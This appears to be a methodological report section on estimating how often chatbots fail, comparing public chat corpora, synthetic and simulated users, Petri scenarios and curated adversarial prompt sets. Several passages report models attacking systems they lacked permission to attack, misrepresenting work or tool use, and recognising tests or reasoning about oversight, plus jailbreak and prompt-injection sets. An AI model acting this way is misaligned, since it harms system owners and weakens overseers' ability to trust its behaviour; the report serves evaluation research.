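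*sharetrawl* extends this approach to nine platforms, and its maintainers update it weekly. In September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations, almost a third of them from ShareChat's list of links. Its main advantage is that it is recent, with 104,778 conversations from 2026, whereas WildChat-4.8M stops in July 2025. The maintainers find links through web archives, code repositories and social media. They approve access requests by hand, for non-commercial research.

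They also warn that shared conversations don't represent all use, because people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". WildChat's users gave their consent before they saw a response. People who share a link have already read the response, and it may be the reason they share. If R is the true failure rate and people are k times as likely to share a failure as an acceptable response, the failure rate among shared responses is

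kR / (kR + 1 − R)

If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and people are 10 times as likely to share a failure as any other response, about 1 in 100 shared responses is a failure. The bias can also lower the measured rate, since people may not share conversations that embarrass them.

Replaying the queries with a new model weakens this bias, because the new model writes its own response. Some of the bias remains, since a query that led one model to produce an outrageous response is more likely than average to do so with another.

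The mix of platforms in such a collection depends on which links a crawler can find. In *sharetrawl*, an automated grader flagged 10.4% of Grok conversations as harmful, 4.1% of ChatGPT ones and 2.3% of Perplexity ones, or 6.15% overall. Grok accounts for a third of the conversations and more than half of the flags. If the platforms were weighted as in ShareChat, where Grok has a tenth of the conversations, the same platform rates would give about 4.5% overall. Neither overall rate describes chatbots in general. The platform rates can't be used to rank the models either, because each one also depends on who uses the model and what they share.

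Comparing results between corpora raises a similar problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, uses both ShareChat and WildChat-4.8M, and cautions that differences between them combine the effects of collection method, geography and model version.

| Corpus | Conversations | Period | Timestamps | User identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million | April 2023 to May 2024 | Yes | Hashed address |
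| WildChat-4.8M, ordinary release | 3.20 million | 2023 to July 2025 | Yes | Hashed address |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | April to August 2023 | No | No |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | ChatGPT and Grok only | Not for most platforms |
| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 | 2022 to September 2026 | For some | No |

### What removing toxic conversations does to a rate

WildChat-4.8M comes in two versions. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the ordinary release has 3.20 million conversations and leaves out 1.54 million toxic ones, about a third of the full set. Researchers have to request access to the full version.

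Leaving out a third of the conversations can change a failure rate by far more than a third. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model fails 100 times per 100,000 responses in the toxic conversations and 5 times per 100,000 in the rest. The full set gives a rate of about 36 per 100,000, and the ordinary release gives 5. On a service where 5% of conversations are toxic, the true rate would be about 10, which is different from both. An analyst with access to the full set can report the toxic and non-toxic rates separately, so readers can weight them by the share of toxic conversations on the service they care about.

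Researchers often clean public chat corpora further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat's first release. It dropped those in which the model refused immediately and those that WildChat's labels mark as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, then drew 100,000 at random. These exclusions make sense for a study of failures that users don't notice, but a failure rate from that sample doesn't cover jailbreaks or harmless requests that the model wrongly refused at the start.

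Some filters are much blunter. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) excludes every conversation that mentions any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, because one prolific user kept writing about them. It also excludes conversations with only one user message, to study longer exchanges. About 59% of conversations in WildChat's first release have a single turn, so a filter like this removes most of the ordinary question-and-answer use.

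### Scripts, duplicates and repeat users

WildChat-4.8M also contains a lot of automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in daily conversations after September 2024, which they traced to programs repeatedly sending the same instructions with different material. They called a conversation templated if it was one of at least 100 that began with the same 500 characters. By this definition, conversations from 774 templates make up 39% of the ordinary release, and those from the ten most common templates make up over 15%.

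The most common template appears 200,698 times, or in 6.3% of the corpus. It is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group's chat. Other templates are for sorting job advertisements or translating recipes. People had apparently connected a free chatbot to their own software.

One template can account for most of a failure rate. If a model fails on the Zexy instructions once in 100 attempts, that template alone adds about 63 failures per 100,000 responses, more than the total rate for most GPT-5.4 categories in the earlier table. Removing all templated conversations shrinks the spikes by more than half, but the remaining traffic still looks abnormal. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore used only conversations from before September 2024 in their main analysis.

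Removing duplicates does not obviously improve a corpus. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* removed exact copies from the ordinary release, which reduced it from 3.20 million conversations to 2.87 million. It then set aside conversations that also appear in the first release and those not in English, leaving 1.02 million. A filter for common opening phrases removed 769,000 of these.

A deduplicated sample shows how a model handles varied requests, but not how often people make each one. Some repetition is real use. Many people open with a bare greeting, for example, and others copy jailbreaks from the internet. Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak, "Narotica", 3,903 times in the first WildChat release, from 211 users, and it produced a toxic response 62% of the time. A filter that drops any opening with 50 or more copies would delete the most popular jailbreaks and make the model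 look safer. Zheng and colleagues left duplicates in LMSYS-Chat-1M to reflect how people used the site, although they suspect that scripts submitted some of them in batches.

It matters more whether the repeated query would be equally common in the traffic that the claim covers. A greeting probably would be, but the Zexy query wouldn't.

Repeat users also make the sample less informative than its size suggests. Ten failures from one person who keeps resending the same story are closer to a single observation than to ten independent ones. Before their main analysis, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, either because they spanned too many countries, states or languages or because they had more than 161 conversations. These were 0.2% of the addresses, but they held about 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the release.

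In Kireyev's set of 29,936 risky WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, allowing for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, so the set was about as informative as 700 independent conversations. The increase may be much smaller for a failure rate over ordinary chat, because Kireyev selected conversations with risky content and was estimating whether a refusal makes people stop chatting. An analyst can check this with WildChat, though not with LMSYS-Chat-1M, by treating each IP address as one unit when calculating the margin of error. This method is imperfect because one person can have several addresses and many people in an office can share one.

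### Testing WildChat against ChatGPT

These faults might have made WildChat useless for predicting how often a current model fails. OpenAI could check, since it can replay WildChat and also see what happened in ChatGPT. It published two overlapping accounts in June 2026. One is the experiment in the deployment simulation paper by Williams and colleagues. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a blog post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also co-wrote the paper, adds two models.

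Both replayed about 100,000 random WildChat conversations with each model and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. The post describes the corpus as one million conversations ending in May 2024. The test therefore covers the first release and is not evidence for using WildChat-4.8M, which includes later spikes.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus GPT-5 and o3 |
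| Accuracy of forecasts | Mean error of 2.44 times | 95% within 1.04 orders of magnitude |
| Comparing models | Picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Mean rank correlation of 0.57 |
| Mean error on misalignment, grader sees reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Mean error on misalignment, grader doesn't | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

In the paper, forecasts from recent private conversations had a mean error of 1.75 times. The mean error with WildChat was higher, at 2.44 times, but that is impressive for conversations that were two to three years old and involved much weaker models. Most categories had average errors within a factor of three.

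A range of 1.04 orders of magnitude in either direction, a factor of about 11, would have covered 95% of the errors. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 failures per 100,000, that range runs from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. This is enough to separate a common failure from a very rare one, but it can't show that a model meets a target of 5 per 100,000.

WildChat was also weak at comparing models. Comparisons based on it identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so a regulator who used it to decide whether a new model was safer than the old one in some category would often be misled. However, Sheahan and Carroll found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's WildChat responses at close to the real rate, even though no earlier model in the conversations had behaved that way.

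The results also seem to depend on the model. If the misalignment averages in the two accounts cover the same categories and weight each model equally, the mean error for GPT-5 and o3 must have been about 5, twice the mean error for the three models in the paper.

### What an outside evaluator would be missing

Outsiders usually can't see the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's graders rely on. Both accounts report tests in which the grader saw only the tool calls and the final response. The mean error on misalignment rose in both, though the increase in the paper was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model hides its doubts. This is to be expected, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

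An outsider would also lack OpenAI's full set of safety systems, which Sheahan and Carroll used to make the replay match ChatGPT as closely as possible. They also used the same grader for the replay and for real traffic, which lets the grader's mistakes partly cancel out. A university team working through the API would have a different system prompt, different tools and its own grader, so its errors would probably be larger than the published ones.

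### Ordinary chat, agents and other companies

For ordinary chat with an OpenAI model, the test justifies using WildChat for rough estimates and for catching large discrepancies. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot produces harassment once per 100,000 responses. A replay that finds 50 per 100,000 is a good reason to question that figure, but 3 per 100,000 is close enough that it gives no reason for doubt. Finding no failures in 100,000 responses gives only limited information, because a failure with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 still has a 5% chance of not appearing.

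Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories they consider most relevant to agents than for the rest. A few very large misses probably account for much of that difference. Nineteen categories and five models give about 95 forecasts, and if 95% of them were within a factor of 11, only about five missed by more.

The six categories include fabricated facts, lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, all of which can affect someone who never uses a coding agent. The real rates in the test came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex. WildChat's conversations are short, and about two-thirds of the sample have two user messages or fewer. They also come from chatbots that couldn't browse the web or edit files, so they give a model few opportunities to lie about a tool. WildChat should match an agent's traffic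 even less closely, and Williams and colleagues say that agents would need a separate validation.

The test also doesn't show that WildChat predicts failure rates at other companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, and their ranking of the models agreed closely with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. But they had no real failure rates from the other three companies to check against. The ranking shows how the models compare on WildChat's queries, as judged by an OpenAI model.

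WildChat may approximate ChatGPT's traffic unusually well because its users came to talk to OpenAI's models. Other products attract different requests. Yan and colleagues classified 63% of user messages to Perplexity as seeking information, compared with 34% for ChatGPT. A corpus full of stories and code could therefore be a tolerable substitute for ChatGPT's logs but a poor one for Perplexity's.

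Other companies could check how well WildChat predicts their models' failure rates without releasing private conversations. Each could replay WildChat with its own model, compare the failure rates with those in its logs, and publish the errors for each category. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that AI companies validate public datasets this way, and suggest building newer ones with long conversations and tool use.

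## Generating synthetic prompts and simulated users

A developer with a new kind of product may have no logs of its own, and no public corpus that resembles its future traffic. It can use software to write the queries instead. If G(x) is the probability that the generator produces query x, testing a model on the generator's output gives

estimate = Σ G(x) · p(x, s)

This equals the failure rate R only if G matches the reference distribution or the mismatches happen to cancel out. A tester therefore needs to know what determines G, and that depends on the kind of generator.

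### What sets the frequencies

The simplest generator is a template, which consists of a sentence with blanks, such as "Is it safe to take [drug] with [drug]?", and a list of words for each blank. The designer chooses how often each word appears. If the program picks uniformly from a list of 500 drugs, an obscure antifungal comes up as often as ibuprofen. The designer could instead weight the list by number of prescriptions. Either way, the designer can calculate the exact probability of every prompt.

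Another method is to give a language model some example prompts, called seeds, and ask it for more. How often each kind of prompt appears then depends on which seeds the designer picks, how many new prompts each one produces, and what the model tends to write. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) started with 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, used a model to turn the requests for advice into general questions, and kept six questions for each of eight themes. Debt and home ownership therefore get equal shares, however often people ask about each. The study also splits its hypothetical users equally between low, medium and high vulnerability. An equal split suits a comparison of these groups, which is the study's purpose, but an average over its users would describe a population in which a third of people are highly vulnerable.

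Good seeds can make synthetic queries much closer to real ones. *CASTLE* (2026) compares search queries generated in several ways with queries that real users typed, using a divergence score that is zero for a perfect match. Queries generated without seeds scored 12.91, those with seeds from a survey scored 1.01, and those with seeds from real queries scored 0.75.

A designer can also give the model a persona, a description of the person it should write as. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, used this method to generate 118,098 searches for Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace. They chose the probability of each personality trait and took the weights for different sentence forms from a study of web searches. But these weights control only the instructions, not what the model writes in response, and more varied prompts are not necessarily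 more realistic. About 47% of 15,304 real queries had one or two words, compared with 0.9% of the synthetic ones. Adding a personality to a plain prompt made the queries slightly less like real traffic, but specifying the sentence form as well brought them closer.

A model can also play the user for a whole conversation. This simulated user receives a goal, reads each of the assistant's replies and writes the next message. The designer chooses the goals, but the simulator's training and instructions, along with the assistant's replies, mostly determine how often the simulated user acts impatient, leaves out a detail or gives up.

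### What a generator offers

A generator can produce as many prompts as the tester can run, which helps when failures are rare. It needs no private conversations, so the tester can publish every prompt. It can also cover uses that don't exist yet, such as requests for an unreleased tool. A simulated user can react to what the new model writes, whereas a replay that samples one response per logged conversation ends before the user reacts.

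Sometimes the tester can also calculate the probability of generating each prompt, either from the template's weights or from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text it writes. The tester can then correct the estimate with importance weights, but only if they also know how common each prompt is in the reference distribution.

### Comparing simulated users with WildChat's users

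In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested how well 24 simulators reproduce the mix of behaviour among real users. They used goals that GPT-4o had extracted from 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, one goal per conversation. Each simulator pursued these same goals in new conversations with a fixed assistant, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

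A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation along six facets:

- how the user makes requests
- how the user responds to the assistant
- what background the user provides, and when
- the user's style, including tone, length and politeness
- the function of each message, under a scheme called DAMSL
- the function of each message, under a simpler set of labels such as "inform" and "request"

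The descriptions leave out the subject of the conversation, so two people who behave alike get similar descriptions even if one wants a spreadsheet formula and the other wants a game. Mehri and colleagues converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and the participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

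For each cluster c, let P(c) be its share of the real conversations and Q(c) its share of the simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions, and it gives different results in each direction:

forward KL = Σ P(c) · log [P(c) / Q(c)]

backward KL = Σ Q(c) · log [Q(c) / P(c)]

Forward KL is large when the simulator misses behaviour common among real users, and backward KL is large when it often produces behaviour that real users rarely show. Suppose half of real users write tersely and half write full sentences, but a simulator writes tersely only 1% of the time. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 1.61 and backward KL is 0.64. If real users were terse 1% of the time and the simulator half the time, the figures would swap.

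Real user behaviour that a simulator misses is usually a more serious problem for a failure rate than behaviour it invents. If a model tends to fail when users are terse, a simulator that never writes tersely will never trigger those failures, and reweighting its conversations cannot recover them. Invented behaviour wastes part of the sample and can add failures that real users would rarely meet, but a tester who recognises it can give it less weight.

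The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence combines both kinds of error. It compares each distribution with their average, M(c) = ½[P(c) + Q(c)], and takes the mean of the results:

JS = ½ Σ P(c) · log [P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) · log [Q(c) / M(c)]

Two samples of real people also differ somewhat, so Mehri and colleagues set a baseline by matching each conversation with one from a different WildChat user who had a similar goal. The table shows this baseline and some of the simulators' results (lower is better).

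| Compared with the WildChat users | JS on coding | JS on writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion, a specialised simulator | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, a simulator trained on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |

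On coding, even the best simulators were almost nine times as far from real users, by this measure, as real users were from each other. The gap was larger on writing. UserLM-8b did best there, but its training data overlaps with the test conversations, so it might do worse on new ones. Larger models were not consistently better.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users in coding conversations, they sounded too much like a polite assistant. It reproduced requests for alternatives and corrections of mistakes fairly well, but not terse messages or blunt orders. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that were rare among real users.

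Combining simulators can help if they have different weaknesses. Mehri and colleagues picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation, and on both tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 came closer to real users than either did alone. The improvement was small. Combining gemma-4-31B-it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, gave a worse match than gemma-4-31B-it alone. Many of the simulators resemble each other, so getting the same failure rate from several is weak evidence that the rate is right.

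Part of the measured gap may come from the assistant, because the real users were talking to older OpenAI models and the simulated ones to Qwen, and people behave differently when they get different replies. The real users also all came from WildChat, so the comparison reflects that group's peculiarities. A more basic limit is that every simulator received its goals from real conversations, in their original proportions. The study therefore tests whether a simulator behaves like a person with a given goal, but not whether a generator would produce the right goals in the right proportions.

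### Whether a generator gets the topics right

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) made that comparison for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a Warsaw university faculty. They used Google's Gemini Notebook with default settings to write 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know and collected 322 questions from 89 of them.

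Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. Internships accounted for 2.2% and 9.7%, respectively. The academic calendar was the subject of 7.5% of the students' questions but didn't appear in the generated set. The JS divergence between the two sets of topics was 0.203 bits, which isn't comparable with the figures from Mehri and colleagues because they used different categories. Random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 bits on average, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. Generating more questions would not have closed it either, since 165 questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set.

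The generated questions made the chatbot's search system look much better than it was. The setup that did best on the generated questions failed to put the right page in its top five results for 10% of them, but for 47% of the students' questions. The gap remained after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, so correcting the topic shares alone would not have fixed the estimate. The students' questions were also shorter, averaging 6.8 words compared with 15.7 for the generated ones.

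Those failure rates cover only the questions that had a suitable page. Another 49% of the students' questions needed live or personal information, or were too vague to match to one page. Every generated question had an answer in the documents, so a test on generated questions can't measure how often the chatbot invents an answer when it has no information.

Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that the students' questions are an imperfect record of use, because people may write less in a survey than to a chatbot. A designer might also get a better match by giving the generator more careful instructions, but to write them, the designer would need to know what students ask about.

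### How simulated users change measured failures

Differences in behaviour between simulated and real users matter to a tester only if they change the failure rate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, served by the same AI agent. The agent failed in 36.4% of tasks with people, but in as few as 22.2% with a simulator. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people. They tended to stay polite when the agent made mistakes and to provide all the information up front. For example, only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

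Zhou and colleagues used the differences they had found to instruct a GPT-5 mini simulator to act more like a person, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall match got worse, and so did the match between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers.

The measured failure rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent failed 33.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 24.1% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

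A tester can't correct a simulated failure rate by multiplying it by a constant, because the direction of the error can depend on the difficulty of the task. When Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in the United States, the simulation overstated failures on the hardest tasks and understated them on moderately difficult ones. Some of the overstatement is probably chance, because the hardest tasks were chosen for having failed in all five simulated runs, and a few of those failures may have been bad luck.

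### Petri's invented scenarios

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, generates conversations to find misbehaviour. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation or behaviour to test. An auditor model plans a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools that the model under test calls. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the conversation for traits such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

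The mix of scenarios comes from the seed library. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds, each run once with each of two auditors. It advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, include situations that may only matter for future models, and drop ideas that are unlikely to be informative. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it doesn't make a scenario's share of the library match its share of real use. Users can also run any subset of the built-in seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, so two teams using the same tool can have different mixes.

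It is therefore surprising that Petri's ranking agreed so closely with Sheahan and Carroll's, which ranked models by how often a judge found anything misaligned in their responses to WildChat prompts. For the eleven models that also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 means identical order, and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri chart from release dates, so the exact figure is a little uncertain.

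Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't know which is right. Ordinary chat may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case both methods measure general quality and the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. The models' release dates may also contribute, because two measures that both improve with newer models will produce similar rankings even if they measure different things.

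Under either explanation, models can rank in the same order on two sets of prompts but fail at very different rates. Suppose three models fail on 1, 2 and 3 of every 1,000 WildChat prompts, and on 10%, 40% and 45% of Petri's scenarios. The rank correlation is 1, but knowing a fourth model's Petri result would not be enough to determine its WildChat rate, let alone its rate in deployment.

Petri's absolute scores also change with the seed library. Suppose a model had a chance to deceive the user in 20 of the 111 seeds in the original release, and did so in half of them, or 9.0% of all scenarios. If none of the 70 seeds added in Petri 2.0 offered such a chance, the same model's rate would fall to 5.5%. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the share of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour is "largely arbitrary".

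### Checks before using a generator

The most useful check is to compare the generated prompts with real prompts that the designer did not use as seeds or to adjust the generator's instructions. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 queries from the intended users before release. That many queries can reveal large errors in the generated prompts' length and main topics, but not whether the generator produces the right share of harmful requests.

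The human queries used to judge a generator should come from people pursuing their own goals where possible. Ventirozos and colleagues asked volunteers and other recruits to write car search queries, most of them based on a description of what an imaginary buyer wanted. These queries averaged 14.3 words, while real ones averaged 4.8, so a generator could match the recruits' queries well and still produce queries very different from real ones.

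Synthetic prompts can match the average of real ones and still be distributed differently. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares synthetic queries with real ones from the logs of a Danish search service. Keyword-style synthetic queries averaged 6.5 words, close to the real average of 7.0, but only 0.2% were single words, compared with 8.8% of real queries. A tester should compare the full distributions of length, topic and behaviour, and also compare two real samples of the same size to see how much difference to expect by chance.

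The tester should then run the same model on the real and generated prompts, with the same grader and serving conditions, and compare the failure rates. This comparison works best for common failures, such as needless refusals, because a small real sample will contain few or no rare ones. If the rates differ greatly, the tester has good reason not to trust the rates from generated prompts. Similar rates for common failures don't prove that the generated prompts give accurate rates for rare ones.

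For simulated users, Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard cases. Running the test again with a different simulator is cheaper. If the failure rate changes by nine percentage points between simulators, as it did for Seshadri and colleagues, the uncertainty is at least nine points, even if each run's margin of error is smaller.

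## Using curated and adversarial prompt sets

A curated prompt set is a collection of prompts chosen to test for particular failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe response to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts in such a set, but OpenAI estimated that only 0.047% of the model's responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic would break the harassment policy.

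### Where the prompts come from

Specialists write some sets from scratch. For GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute built simulated hacking exercises based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

Other sets come from earlier models' failures. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are ChatGPT conversations in which its existing models responded badly. The company introduced them because its recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set, which, according to the GPT-5 system card, no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. OpenAI also tests factual accuracy on conversations that users flagged for containing errors.

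Testers also collect attacks. OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreaks against GPT models and kept a fixed set of those jailbreaks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, supplied 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page to hijack an agent that reads it.

A tester can also select prompts by topic, whether or not any model failed on them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and reported separate results for prompts that were harmless, clearly malicious, or "dual-use" (seemingly legitimate, but with answers that could help someone do harm). Those results are easier to connect to real use, because the selection didn't depend on how a model had responded.

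### What the percentage measures

If C(x) is the share of the set that consists of query x, the expected result is

set rate = Σ C(x) · p(x, s)

This conditional rate is the chance of failure given that the query comes from this set. It has the same form as the failure rate R, but the people who built the set determined C, whereas users determine the operational profile. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on Challenging Prompts with the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT after release.

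| Kind of content | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe in real traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |

The ratios differ so much that the set ranks the problems by frequency in the wrong order. On the set, graphic violence was two and a half times as common as disallowed sexual content, but in real traffic it was an eighth as common.

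OpenAI does use a fixed ratio for one test, which measures whether a model's responses show harmful stereotypes when the user has a typically male or female name. The test uses more than 600 prompts chosen to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, and OpenAI divides the score by 10 before reporting it. The prompts came from cases in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed a lot of bias. Dividing by 10 correctly estimates a new model's bias in ordinary use only if that model is also ten times as biased on these prompts.

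Choosing prompts because a model failed on them also makes that model look worse than its successors. Suppose model A and its successor, model B, each fail on 10 of 1,000 prompts, with two failures in common. On a set made from A's ten failures, A has a failure rate of 100% and B has a rate of 20%, although both fail on 1% of the full 1,000. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra, where it expected the older models to do worse because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models.

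### Why testers still need them

Some failures are too rare to find in a sample of traffic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million would probably miss. A tester who can describe the situation in which a failure would occur can write it as a prompt and run it a thousand times.

OpenAI did this after an incident in which its models attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face during difficult hacking exercises. It took some of the hardest exercises and put a second copy of the answer in a system the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Few ordinary users would put a model in this position, but the result matters a great deal to anyone who does.

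A constructed test also lets the tester change one thing at a time. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled this out more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. The effect of a sentence or two would be hard to isolate in logged traffic, because conversations with different instructions usually differ in many other ways.

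Every model can receive the same prompts, so differences in traffic can't explain differences in their failure rates. The comparison can still be unfair if the scenario targets one model's weaknesses more than another's. Anthropic warns that models might fail at different rates in its constructed scenarios partly because its researchers didn't find the version most likely to make each model fail.

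### Testing Challenging Prompts as a forecast

A prompt set that gives the wrong absolute failure rates could still be useful for forecasting if its rates rose and fell with the real ones. Williams and colleagues tested this for the nine kinds of harmful content that the Challenging Prompts set covers. They compared the set with deployment simulation, which uses the new model to replay logged conversations.

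To turn a test result into a forecast, they assumed a straight-line relationship between the logarithms of the two rates:

log q = α · log x + β

Here x is the model's failure rate on the set and q is its failure rate in real traffic. They estimated α and β separately for each category from three earlier models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), then put GPT-5.4's x into the equation to forecast its q. Doubling x doubles the forecast if α is 1 and has no effect if α is 0.

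Each fit estimates two numbers from only three models, and some of the fitted lines are strange. For hate, the published rates give an α of about 0.16, so doubling the failure rate on the test raises the forecast by only 12%. For violent wrongdoing, α is about −0.6, so a higher failure rate on the test lowers the forecast.

The largest forecast errors came from failure counts of zero. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, none of the three earlier models had failed on the set either, so the fit relied on a small correction that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000, and the real rate was 4.6. The forecast for violence was much closer, at 12.1 against a real rate of 13.7.

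The replay gave a better forecast than the set in six of the nine categories, and its average score was also better (one-sided p = 0.047). This evidence is weaker than it appears because, although Williams and colleagues had registered the comparison in advance, they found and corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts after seeing the real rates. Before the correction, the replay was ahead in eight categories (p = 0.006). The correction made their own method look less impressive, so there's little reason to suspect that they made it to get a better result, but they still say that the final comparison should not count as confirmatory.

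They also checked whether each method predicted the direction of change in 27 cases (nine categories across three releases). They did this by comparing the old and new models' results on the set, without a fitted line.

| Real change in the failure rate | Cases | Challenging Prompts correct | Replay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 9 | 8 |
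| All | 27 | 16 | 20 |

For large changes, the set did about as well as chance, and the replay was wrong only once. Both missed the rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

Three of the set's six misses on large changes were for extremism. No model failed on any of its extremism prompts, so the set showed no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as a wrong prediction each time. Without extremism, the set was right in 7 of 10 large changes and the replay in 9. Across all 24 remaining cases, the set was right in 16 and the replay in 17. The replay's advantage therefore depends heavily on one category. The set missed a more than fivefold rise in the rate of extremist content from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but harder extremism prompts might have detected it.

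Even when the direction of change on the set was right, the size could be far off. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the hate prompts fell by a factor of more than seven, from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the rate in real traffic roughly halved.

### When a model recognises a test

Test prompts are often recognizable as tests. Williams and colleagues measured this by showing GPT-5.2, in a fresh session, full conversations it had produced earlier and asking whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's original reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any discussion of how someone might grade or oversee its work.

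| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
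| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

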